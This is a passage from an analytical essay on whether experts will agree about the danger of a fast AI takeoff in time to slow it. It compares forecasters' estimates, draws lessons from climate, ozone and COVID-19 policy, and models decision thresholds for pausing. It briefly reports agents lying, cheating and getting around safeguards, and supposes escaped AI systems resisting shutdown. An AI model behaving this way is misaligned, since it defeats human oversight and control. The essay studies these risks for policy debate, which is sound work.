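Other prominent sceptics wrote too early to show whether the later evidence changed their minds. Naam's essay came out in September. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) considers a sudden takeoff unlikely because each new model has needed exponentially more computing power, but he published this three days before METR's assessment.

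### Kokotajlo and Erdil

A conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is the clearest comparison since the assessment. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Patel puts Erdil's figure at around 20%, while Erdil says 10–20%.

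Kokotajlo's and Erdil's estimates are at least 1.4 nats apart in log-odds, and further apart if Kokotajlo's is well above 50% or Erdil's is below 20%. A single research result as strong as those in the earlier examples would raise Erdil's estimate from 20% to 50%. The gap in log-odds would remain, but neither could then call an explosion improbable.

With the monthly readings from the earlier example, such a gap causes only a short delay. If everyone interprets the evidence the same way, then in a one-year takeoff someone who starts at 50% reaches 90% about two and a half weeks before someone who starts at 20%, and about three and a half weeks before someone who starts at 10%.

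The gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's dates can overstate how much they disagree. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Suppose Erdil gives a 20% chance to an explosion that brings full automation before 2029, and spreads the other 30 percentage points needed to reach his median over the following eleven years. If strong evidence raised the chance of an explosion to just over 50%, his median would jump from 2040 to before 2029. Two people who seem more than a decade apart can therefore come to agree suddenly, just by weighing the evidence.

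Erdil doesn't think the existing evidence justifies much confidence that a feedback loop would last long on a fixed stock of chips. The economists disagree about the same question, and a faster pace at Anthropic only partly answers it.

The two also made predictions for 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam platform and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If 2027 brings only these advances, Kokotajlo should lower his estimate, but perhaps not by much, because he allows that AI may take until 2028 or 2029 to automate AI research.

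### A change of mind is news

People who write about AI for a living are a poor sample of believers and sceptics. They read the same reports and each other's posts, and they are more likely to publish when they have something new to say. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people who follow AI have just changed their minds. If half of those 100 write about it, and a tenth of the other 900 write something, readers will see 140 essays. More than a third of the essays will be by people who changed their minds, though they make up only a tenth of the group.

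Writers may also converge by deferring to one another. In August, Kokotajlo chose a longer estimate for one of the model's main inputs partly because Lifland and another researcher favoured one. Deferring to them was reasonable, but it makes later agreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland weaker evidence that both are right. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each camp was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind signals new information. Views within a camp could therefore stay the same for years and then shift together within weeks.

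A panel avoids the first problem, because it asks the same people again whether or not they have anything to announce. The institute's panel gave much later dates than the AI Futures Project. In spring 2026 its members forecast when most of them would agree that AGI exists, defined as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it did happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, which implies roughly a 20% chance overall by 2039. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

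The definitions differ, and panellists may not agree that AGI exists until some time after it does. But the panel and the forecasters who write about an explosion disagreed with each other far more than members of either group disagreed among themselves. The panel answered six months before METR published its assessment. If the panel answers the same question again and gives dates decades earlier, that would be much better evidence of convergence than essays are.

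### Agreement among those who decide

If Irving is right that fewer than ten people could slow AI down, even a perfect survey of experts would miss most of them. The test for company heads and political leaders is whether the same people now give the same precise claim a higher probability than before.

Researchers could also ask company heads in advance what evidence would change their minds. In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of rapid acceleration, given several hypothetical evaluation results. Company heads' answers to such questions would show how much weight they give each kind of evidence. If two of them gave very different answers, more evidence of that kind would not quickly bring them to agree.

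Believers and sceptics would not need identical probabilities to agree on policy. One sceptic in the 2023 collaboration thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance. Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that the world needs a plan and that antagonising China is a mistake if a treaty may be necessary. But they disagree about slowing down. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, while Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI unless they slow the companies down substantially.

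Yudkowsky suggests that people can tell doubt from fear of standing out by asking whether they would feel much readier to act if everyone else shared their probability and thought it right to act on it. If so, uncertainty was not holding them back. Company heads have a further reason to hesitate because, as Decker argues, a leading company that pauses alone may let its rivals catch up. Several company heads could already be willing to slow down together without saying so. Interviews and essays would not reveal that, but confidential answers to the same question might.

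## What do earlier disputes show about agreement and delay?

Governments have had to deal with growing dangers before while experts still disagreed about them. Three well-documented cases unfolded at very different speeds.

| Case | First warning | Broad scientific agreement | Effective action | How fast the harm grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1896 | Between the late 1970s and 1990 | First binding targets in 1997, not yet enough | About 0.2 °C of warming a decade in recent decades |
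| Ozone layer | 1974 | March 1988, on the cause of the ozone hole | Treaty signed in September 1987 | The hole grew over decades, to a record size in 2006 |
| COVID-19 in England | End of December 2019 | About 13 March 2020, on how far it had spread | Lockdown on 23 March 2020 | Cases doubled every three to four days at first |

The dates of agreement are the least exact, because scientists rarely all change their minds on a particular day.

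### Climate change

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate of how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Cotra (2026) estimates in *Science and speculation* that something like a scientific consensus took about eighty more years. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first report in 1990, 94 years after Arrhenius's estimate.

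Scientists agreed that emissions were warming the planet long before they agreed by how much. The usual measure is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. According to *Historical and future learning about climate sensitivity*, the IPCC's fifth report, from 2013, gave the same range for climate sensitivity as the Charney Report did in 1979.

Several economists have calculated whether an ideal learner could have learned faster. The learner starts with a prior, sees a new global temperature every year and updates by Bayes' rule. In *Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution*, Kelly and Kolstad (1999) made the learner uncertain about the ocean's heat capacity, which affects how quickly the planet warms. Random weather hides much of the signal, and learning takes about 90 years. Higher emissions strengthen the signal and speed up learning, so a government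 that cuts emissions also slows its own learning. Similarly, if AI companies slow down their research, evidence about whether it would have kept accelerating could stop arriving.

*The Climate Change Learning Curve* (Leach, 2007) assumes a learner who doesn't know how strongly temperature responds to carbon or how long a random warm or cold spell tends to last. A long run of warm years could then come from emissions or from chance, so learning can take on the order of thousands of years. A sceptic who credits faster AI progress to bigger budgets has a similar problem telling the causes apart.

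Real climate scientists didn't need thousands of years. Leach's learner has only a temperature record, while they also knew how carbon dioxide absorbs heat and had evidence from ice cores and the oceans. The calculation is a better guide to what can be proved from one noisy series than to how long a scientific field needs.

People also don't need to know the exact answer to choose a policy. Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, confirm that estimating climate sensitivity to within 5% takes 50 to 100 years. But if the true value is moderate, the learner in their model can rule out very high values with 99% confidence in less than a decade. The remaining uncertainty hardly affects the best policy. Even if doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 5 °C, well above the learner's initial estimate, emissions come within 1% of the ideal level after 14 years. Similarly,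 people might agree that an AI takeoff needs slowing without agreeing on how strong the feedback is.

That result is encouraging, but Kelly and Tan's model has a single planner who sets emissions for the whole world without having to persuade anyone. High climate sensitivity, the more worrying case, also takes longer to identify because a more sensitive climate takes longer to respond fully. *Historical and future learning about climate sensitivity* estimates that temperature and ocean data could distinguish a sensitivity of 1.5 °C from one of 3 °C by 2030, but 4.5 °C from 6 °C only by 2065.

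An AI takeoff differs here because stronger feedback shows up sooner. But as the monthly readings showed, stronger feedback shortens a takeoff more than it shortens the time needed to detect it. So waiting for proof works worst in the most dangerous cases for both climate and AI, though for different reasons.

Agreement about the climate also did not bring effective action. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992 and binding targets in Kyoto in 1997. As Grundmann recounts, the industrialised countries pledged to cut emissions to 5% below their 1990 level by 2008–2012. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990. In the terms used for a takeoff, A ended around 1990, when the first IPCC report appeared, and L has still not ended decades later.

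Delaying emissions cuts by decades does harm, some of it irreversible, but late cuts still help because every tonne that people don't emit reduces global warming. Efforts to slow a takeoff, by contrast, might stop working altogether after some point.

### The ozone layer

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays between 1976 and 1978, before any government regulation. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and monitoring but, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, contained no controls on the chemicals. Governments agreed to controls when they signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after the first warning.

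Much of the science was still in dispute when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, called the science speculative in a 2001 address to the American Physical Society. Computer models had given different and often contradictory predictions each time scientists refined them. Measurements had not shown the predicted ozone loss over the middle latitudes or any of the predicted harm. Scientists had discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica but did not prove that CFCs had caused it until March 1988, six months after the signing. Governments then tightened the treaty quickly, and the list of controlled substances grew from eight to more than 90.

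The Montreal Protocol is the best historical example of action before agreement, but its negotiators already agreed on important points. Benedick considers international scientific consensus crucial to the treaty. In 1984, NASA and other organisations began a joint research effort, which gave countries with incompatible positions a common body of data and analysis. The negotiators lacked proof of the cause, but they agreed that if the theory was right, the effects would be global and fatal within decades. With AI, people also disagree about the stakes, so an equally uncertain theory would probably persuade fewer of them.

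Acting on CFCs was also fairly cheap. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news outlet, reports that DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs with a quarter of the market, identified a replacement for one of its main products in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. As alternatives improved, the case for a treaty depended less on scientific certainty. An AI company has no comparable substitute for making its models more capable, which is what it competes on.

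The ozone case does resemble AI in having a few powerful producers, and those producers had their own reasons to want better evidence. In 1985, the British government stopped funding scientists in Antarctica who were finding disturbing losses of ozone. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, which opposed controls, paid for the work instead because it wanted the question settled so that its members could plan. An AI company might give evaluators access for the same reason, even if it suspects it won't like their findings.

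The damage continued after the treaty because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. Burgess (2015) reports in *Benchmarks* that the hole kept growing through the 1990s and reached a record 27 million square kilometres in 2006, 19 years after the signing. The world could tolerate a long wait because the harm grew slowly. Stopping a training run should take effect much sooner, but models already released or stolen would remain in use, much as CFCs remained in the atmosphere.

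*Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018) compares the two environmental cases. Governments acted swiftly on ozone even though the science developed late, while efforts to control warming had failed despite many decades of research on carbon dioxide. Grundmann explains this by distinguishing tame problems, which have a recognisable solution, from wicked ones, where people disagree even about what would count as a solution. Slowing AI has elements of both. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, so slowing AI is technically more like banning CFCs than replacing fossil fuels. But some people want superintelligence as soon as possible, whereas nobody wanted a thinner ozone layer.

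### COVID-19

COVID-19 is the only one of these cases in which days mattered. China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia to the World Health Organization at the end of December 2019. Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called February 2020 "a lost month" in her statement on the inquiry's *Module 2 Report*. The UK's four governments knew that, in a reasonable worst case, up to 80% of people would catch the virus.

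According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, limited testing hid how far the virus had spread. By 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times the earlier estimates. The government advised people to limit social contact on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, calculated what would have happened if England had issued its advice and locked down earlier. They estimated that the daily growth factor for cases was about 1.21 at first, 1.06 after the advice took effect and 0.96 after the lockdown took effect. They then simulated the epidemic 100,000 times for each start date.

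| Start of measures | Confirmed cases by 1 June 2020 | Total deaths by 1 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual dates | 158,000 | 46,400 |
| One week earlier | 41,000 | 12,000 |
| Two weeks earlier | 10,500 | 3,100 |

Locking down one week earlier would have prevented 74% of confirmed cases and halved the time in full lockdown, from 69 days to 35. Locking down two weeks earlier would have prevented 93% of cases. These percentages follow almost entirely from the first growth factor. At 1.21 a day, cases multiply by 3.8 in a week and by 14 in two weeks, so locking down that much earlier leaves about 26% or 7% of the total.

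By the same arithmetic, a count that is too low by a factor of four is about a week out of date when cases grow this fast.

The study has several limits. Arnold and colleagues used only cases confirmed in hospitals and public laboratories, and they assumed that the share of patients who die stays the same however full the hospitals are. They are less certain about deaths than about cases, partly because care homes arguably had a separate epidemic, which a lockdown would have done less to control. They also attribute all the slowdown to government measures.

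Other methods give smaller effects. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* uses a more detailed model, in which locking down a week earlier cuts deaths in England's first wave from 48,600 to 25,600 (47%). The 25,600 estimate has a wide range, from 15,900 to 38,400. This model changes only the date of the lockdown, while Arnold and colleagues also changed the date of the advice that came before it. *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, a comparison of US counties, finds that acting one day earlier lowered the death rate by 2.4%. If that effect compounds, acting a week earlier would lower it by about 16%.

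The statistician Simon Wood goes further and argues that infections were probably already falling before each of the UK's lockdowns, because people had changed their behaviour on their own or in response to milder measures. If he is right, much of the benefit credited to an earlier lockdown is doubtful. The inquiry nevertheless concluded in November 2025 that the first lockdown should have come a week sooner and that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England. More than five years after that lockdown, with all the data available, experts still disagreed about how much difference a week would have made. People who wait for agreement on how well an AI slowdown would work may never get it, and trying one may not settle the question.

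Scientists were not always ahead of the politicians, either. By 12 March the attempt to contain the virus had failed, but the scientific advisers did not recommend a change of strategy because they didn't know how widely the virus was spreading. According to the BBC, the inquiry found that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, did not want the UK to be the first to abandon containment and preferred to wait for the World Health Organization. The students in the smoke-filled room similarly took their cue from the people around them. Company heads and governments that watch each other during a takeoff could lose time in the same way.

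The harm done by delay in the epidemic is only a rough guide to the harm delay could do with AI. In March 2020, the epidemic doubled almost twice in a week. In Chan and colleagues' model, nearly two doublings of AI software take about eight months at the start of the takeoff but less than a month by the ninth doubling. These doublings do not correspond to a number of deaths, because more capable software is not harmful in itself. A late lockdown also still worked because the virus could not resist it, whereas AI systems that had escaped human control might be able to resist a late shutdown.

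### Cotra's argument

In an essay published on 1 May 2026, Ajeya Cotra asks whether people will agree about AI risks in time. Cotra compares science to a court, which excludes some evidence that a perfectly rational person would use, such as rumours about where the defendant was. Science has similarly conservative rules about which evidence and arguments count, so it reaches the truth much more slowly than an ideal Bayesian would, and more slowly than some farsighted individuals, such as Arrhenius, did.

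Cotra thinks science's rules of evidence are worth having. People will never agree on priors, but science can gather so much evidence for some facts that the priors stop mattering. Preregistration, replication and peer review also protect against bias better than trusting individuals to be virtuous. Cotra therefore has more sympathy than most people with similar worries for *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from the newsletter formerly called AI Snake Oil, despite strongly disagreeing with its view of AI risk. If governments relied less on science, Cotra would expect vaccine bans and other destructive policies sooner than careful AI regulation. Loosening a court's rules would likewise probably give the state more freedom to punish inconvenient people, rather than produce correct verdicts faster.

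Arguments about superintelligence are speculative, as Arrhenius's arguments about global warming once were, and Cotra accepts that society should treat them differently from established science. But she argues that AI changes much faster than scientists can study it, so following that sensible rule has "a serious chance of getting us killed". One example of research failing to keep up is METR's trial of AI coding tools, whose design became unworkable within a year.

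The essay then gives reasons for hope. Ten or fifteen years ago, people imagined that superintelligence might arrive without warning. They debated whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision, and everyone now knows that people do all three. There are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards, and more researchers take catastrophic risks seriously as each new model appears. Cotra also thinks that much basic research remains undone and would be very easy to do.

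The evidence will almost certainly never be as solid as it is for tobacco and lung cancer. But a consensus only requires the relevant scientists to agree, which they can do through experiments, shared experience, argument and seeing whose predictions come true. Cotra sees a chance of a consensus strong enough to motivate serious technical standards before it is too late. Because AI improves so quickly, this could even be easier than it was for climate change, with consensus "dragged along at the speed of AI". The essay doesn't put a number on the chance of such a consensus, and a reader, Will Kiely, asked how large Cotra thinks it is.

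### Does the evidence keep up?

Each new model gives researchers something to test and brings new incidents, so if models arrive twice as often, this kind of evidence does too. But the incidents Cotra mentions are mostly evidence about danger. An agent that cheats on a task, for example, shows little about whether AI research will keep speeding itself up.

Other evidence takes a fixed amount of time. METR's review at Anthropic took eleven weeks, and a month-long task still takes an expert a month. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss his idea that the outside world limits the pace of AI itself. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, have to wait for failures on real roads, and people may not want to be test subjects. If all AI progress depended on real-world data like this, the evidence and the takeoff would slow down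 together. But software research inside an AI company needs much less of that data, so a takeoff could move faster than the evidence about how AI behaves elsewhere.

Suppose scientists would need 24 months to reach a consensus at today's pace of AI progress. They would spend 18 of those months waiting for new models and incidents, and the other six on trials with people, peer review and meetings, which take just as long however fast AI improves.

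| Pace of AI progress | Time to consensus | AI progress in that time, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 24 months | 24 months' worth |
| 4 times faster | 10.5 months | 42 months' worth |
| 10 times faster | 7.8 months | 78 months' worth |

The scientists agree sooner when AI progresses faster, but AI is much more capable by the time they do. If slowing it stops working after five years' worth of progress at today's pace, they agree in time at four times that pace, with four and a half months left to act, but too late at ten times. If all 24 months could shrink in proportion to the speed of AI progress, they would always agree after two years' worth of progress, but the time left to act would still shrink as AI sped up.

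### Do institutions keep up?

Institutions can move much faster than the history of climate policy suggests. The inquiry found that the UK government's scientific advisers provided high-quality advice "at extreme pace" in 2020. The country was in lockdown ten days after the true spread became clear. In December the UK approved a vaccine, less than a year after the first reports of the disease. This is probably the best historical support for Cotra, since both scientists and governments sped up in response to a fast-moving danger. They still fell behind, because cases could multiply almost sevenfold in ten days at the growth rate Arnold and colleagues estimate.

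Governments could also see from Italy's full hospitals what would happen if they waited, and that evidence was hard to dispute. Italy locked down on 9 March, and other European countries followed over the next week. An AI takeoff might not provide such visible evidence, because much of it could happen inside a few companies. Faster research would then produce more data for the people with access to it, without putting the same pressure on governments to act.

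## When does it make sense to act before people agree?

Decision-makers can act before people agree. Governments did so when they signed the Montreal Protocol, and Irving wants AI companies to pause even though he expects the main disputes to stay open. Decision-makers only need a probability of danger high enough to justify the downsides of slowing down, which can be far below the 90% at which believer and sceptic count as agreeing.

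### How high a probability?

Let p be the probability of a dangerous takeoff if nobody slows it, C the loss from slowing AI development, and D the harm from a dangerous takeoff that nobody stops. Let q be the probability that agreement arrives in time if the danger is real.

Slowing now costs C whether or not the danger is real. Waiting costs nothing if there is no danger. If there is, waiting costs C when agreement arrives in time and D when it doesn't. Waiting is therefore the better choice only if

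p(qC + (1 − q)D) < C.

Suppose D is 100 times C. Someone who puts the danger at 5% should act now if q is below about 0.81, and someone who puts it at 60% should act now if q is below about 0.99. If q is 0.5, the expected loss from waiting is 2.5C for the first person and 30C for the second, while the loss from acting is C for both. Both should therefore act now, even though their log-odds differ by more than three nats.

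Solving the inequality for p gives the threshold above which acting now is better:

p = 1 / [q + (1 − q)D/C].

| Chance of timely agreement (q) | Threshold if D = 10C | Threshold if D = 100C | Threshold if D = 1,000C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |

In the worked example with monthly readings, if slowing takes four months, agreement comes early enough in somewhat fewer than half of one-year takeoffs and in nearly all three-year ones. Someone who thinks the two lengths are equally likely would therefore put q at about 0.7, which makes the threshold 3.3% if D is 100C.

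In the one-year takeoff, the sceptic who started at 1% agreed about ten days too late. If the threshold for acting were 2%, the same sceptic would need only 0.7 nats of evidence instead of 6.8, and would act just before the halfway point, with six months left.

Under the model, acting is not always better than waiting. The median sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration started with a probability of 0.1%. If D is 100C, that person should wait even if timely agreement is impossible, because the threshold for acting is 2%. Reaching it would take about three nats of evidence.

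### How the disagreement comes back

The model assumes that slowing always works. If it prevents the harm only with probability s, D in the formula becomes sD, the expected harm that slowing prevents. With D at 100C and q at 0.5, the person at 5% should act now only if s is above 39%, and the person at 60% only if s is above 2.3%. So if both think slowing has a 20% chance of working, only the person at 60% should act now.

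The model also assumes that waiting has no downside if the danger isn't real. In practice, people who wait might still come to believe in a danger that doesn't exist and slow AI development needlessly, which makes waiting slightly less attractive.

Believers and sceptics probably also disagree about q. Someone who expects a takeoff to last for years will expect plenty of time to notice it. If the person at 5% puts q at 0.9, their threshold is 9% and they should wait. If the person at 60% puts q at 0.3, their threshold is 1.4% and they should act. Both accept that a small probability of danger can justify acting, but they still disagree about whether to act now because they disagree about how fast a takeoff would be.

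Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If he is right, waiting a few months for better evidence would do little harm. He also fears that a pause by the leading companies would use up the lead that lets them take precautions. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he writes that his views are independent of it.

C is just as contentious. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises an argument by Scott Alexander that safety regulations would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model. Justifying a rule that cheap would take much less evidence of danger than justifying a pause, provided the rule did some good. The post accepts most of Alexander's points but rejects his conclusion.

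Some people object to regulation for reasons that have little to do with money. Reece (2026) quotes the technology newsletter Stratechery, whose author would rather take the gamble than have a national or global regulator of intelligence: "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well." Reece isn't sure about this view. For someone who is sure of it, C is very large, and better measurements of AI progress would do little to change it.

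The people who decide whether to slow AI down may also weigh the downsides differently from everyone else. Dean Ball, who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan, predicted in an interview with Robert Wiblin that near-term political and economic incentives would drive AI policy more than long-term risk. A politician who supports a slowdown may lose votes at the next election, while most of the harm from a takeoff would fall on other people.

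*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* illustrates a similar conflict with an example in which the risk of deploying a superintelligent system falls by 10% every year, while humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction every year from other causes. If a safe superintelligence would end those other dangers, it is worth waiting until the deployment risk falls to about 1%. But most people care more about their own survival than about humanity's, and they are more likely to die in any given year than humanity is to go extinct. By the same calculation, someone with a 1% chance of dying each year, who cares only about surviving, should accept a deployment risk of about 9%. A company head who reasons this way would deploy the system much too early for everyone else.

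### Keeping options open

When a decision is hard to undo and people expect to learn more later, an option that leaves their choices open is worth more than its average payoff suggests. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this general argument for caution in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974).

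Suppose a dam built today is worth 60. The valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and people will learn which next year. The valley is worth 50 on average, which is less than the dam. But waiting a year is better than building now, because people can then keep the valley if it is worth 100 and otherwise build a dam worth 55, for an average of 77.5. The extra 17.5 over building now comes from keeping the option open, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

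A takeoff that people can't stop is like building the dam, and slowing down is like leaving the valley alone. The word "waiting" is confusing here, because waiting for agreement while AI companies carry on is like letting the dam be built.

The argument favours slowing only if people learn something during the slowdown. If nobody found out what the valley was worth, a year's delay would reduce the value of the dam from 60 to 55. If Irving is right that it may be impossible to settle whether a superintelligent system is safe without observing it, researchers would learn less from a pause than its supporters hope. Researchers could still test existing models and develop better safety methods, which might reduce the danger even if nobody could measure by how much.

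Slowing AI development can also do irreversible harm. People may die of diseases that a more advanced AI could have helped cure. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, worries most that international limits would concentrate power and centralise AI development, and that badly chosen ones would give authoritarian regimes an advantage. AI progress could also build up during a slowdown and then reach a society that has had no chance to adapt.

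When both choices are partly irreversible, one can still be better than the other. Suppose waiting a year might mean that nobody can ever build the dam. Waiting is still better on average unless the chance of this is above 64%, and that threshold would be lower if the valley were less valuable or the dam more valuable. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore can't show by itself that people should slow AI. Whether they should also depends on how likely each irreversible loss is and how bad it would be.

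Carlsmith makes a strong case for "building the brakes", or having the option to slow down if stronger evidence appears. This can be worthwhile even for people who are still below the threshold for using them. It should require giving up less than a slowdown would, and it shortens the action lag, so agreement is more likely to come in time.

### Would people restart AI development after a pause?

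A pause keeps options open only if people can end it. wolajacy doubts that they could, and attributes AI progress to cheaper computing in the long run and growing investment in the short run. Investment depends on momentum, borrowing costs and market sentiment, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long period with little funding or interest.

This objection could matter more than most disagreements about p. Suppose that never developing superintelligence would be as bad as D, and that a temporary pause would be a hundredth as bad. The next table shows how probable danger must be to justify acting now if q is 0.5.

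| Chance that a pause becomes permanent | Threshold for acting now |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 68% |

If a pause has an even chance of becoming permanent, someone who puts the danger at 60% should wait rather than pause now. So two people who agree about the danger can still make opposite choices. For most estimates of the danger, the choice depends on whether they expect investors to come back after a pause.

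Grace thinks people would almost certainly return to building superintelligence after a pause, though she allows that she may be missing something. If it is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. She compares the worry that they would never return to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* argues similarly that people who are too cautious have a thousand years to correct the mistake, and that society has changed so much in the last hundred that it is unlikely to stay stuck. The post also acknowledges that too much caution could delay AGI for a long time and deprive people of many everyday benefits.

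wolajacy's own account of the two forces helps Grace's side. If computing keeps getting cheaper during an AI winter, a project that is too expensive for nervous investors today will eventually be affordable to far more people. AI has also been through winters before, in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, and funding came back both times. This is evidence against a permanent halt, but not against a delay of ten or twenty years. Nor does it cover a legal ban that governments are able to enforce and unwilling to lift.

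A long delay would still be a heavy loss for people who are already old or ill. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recommends brain preservation to them as a better gamble than superintelligence. It adds that, as far as its authors know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in danger for the chance of a cure. Brain preservation is unproven, so the recommendation will persuade only people who already think superintelligence very dangerous. The point about asking patients is a fair objection to anyone who claims to speak for them, on either side of the debate.

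### The costs of acting too early

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), a scientific review of AI risks with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about the risks takes time to collect and is hard to assess. If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be exposed to serious harm. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

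The simple model leaves out half of this dilemma because it treats early and late action as equally effective. Suppose an early measure has a 40% chance of preventing the harm, while one designed with better evidence has an 80% chance. If there is a 50% chance that the later measure comes too late (q = 0.5), its overall chance of preventing the harm is also 40%. Acting early then has no advantage, even for someone who is certain of the danger. If the early measure instead has a 60% chance of working and D is 100C, the threshold for acting early is about 5%.

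That calculation assumes governments get only one attempt. If they can improve a poor early measure later, as they did with the Montreal Protocol, acting early is much more attractive. Entrenchment is most worrying for rules that create powerful beneficiaries or new institutions, since both may resist changes.

Better tests would ease the dilemma for everyone. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy website, recommends testing models for as long as they are in use, because results from controlled environments often don't predict real-world performance. Eleven jurisdictions have set up public institutes or similar bodies to evaluate AI models. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order establishing a voluntary framework for government tests of the most advanced models. Such tests could make timely agreement more likely, which is also a reason to wait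 for it. Whether agreement would then come soon enough depends on how long a takeoff lasts.

In her November post, Grace argues that the harm from too much regulation is minuscule compared with the harm from too little. She isn't very worried about badly designed regulation either, because she expects it would usually cause an unintended slowdown. In the model's terms, she thinks that D is enormously larger than C and that most mistakes in regulation only add to C.

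The strongest objection to acting early is that regulation could add to the danger. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* tells several short stories in which this happens. Its author doesn't expect all of them to come true, and some are mutually exclusive by design, but would expect more than one of the patterns to appear if governments regulated AI heavily. Carlsmith also lists backlash and political polarisation, which could make it harder to slow AI later, when a slowdown would be better justified.

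Even a small chance that a slowdown backfires matters when D is large. If D is 100C, a 1% chance that a botched slowdown causes a disaster of size D adds another C to the cost of acting. With q at 0.5, that raises the threshold from 2% to about 4%. Grace's conclusion still holds for someone who puts the danger at 60%, because the danger is then much more likely than the backfire. It looks much weaker to someone who puts the danger at 3%. The larger D is, the more important it is to know whether a measure reduces the danger, and the less important it is to know the measure's cost.

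### Can anyone estimate the probability?

All of these calculations need a value for p. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction from AI well enough for governments to use it. Part of their case is that a liberal democracy cannot legitimately limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bases costly rules on a forecast therefore owes the public an explanation of where the number came from.

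They consider three ways in which a forecaster might convince a sceptic. The first is to count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened. The second is to rely on a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency depends on size, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics. The third is to rely on personal judgement, but people's judgements differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave at least 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave practically zero.

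A good track record doesn't show whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster might overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling the two apart by their scores under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

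They also suspect estimates are too high. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to work on it, and a high estimate has become a sign of commitment among people who worry about AI safety. Some scoring rules also give an infinite penalty to forecasters who assign zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number.

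Molly Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that such probabilities can still be useful for policy. People can use them to track who predicts AI progress well, and they can complement scenarios and qualitative predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this for milestones in AI progress, but they object that skill at predicting milestones may not carry over to predicting extinction.

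This distinction is useful for a takeoff because the probability of a dangerous takeoff is the probability that one happens multiplied by the probability that it is dangerous if it does. Evaluators can collect evidence about the probability of a takeoff, as METR did at Anthropic. The probability that it would be dangerous is still mostly a matter of judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies to it almost fully.

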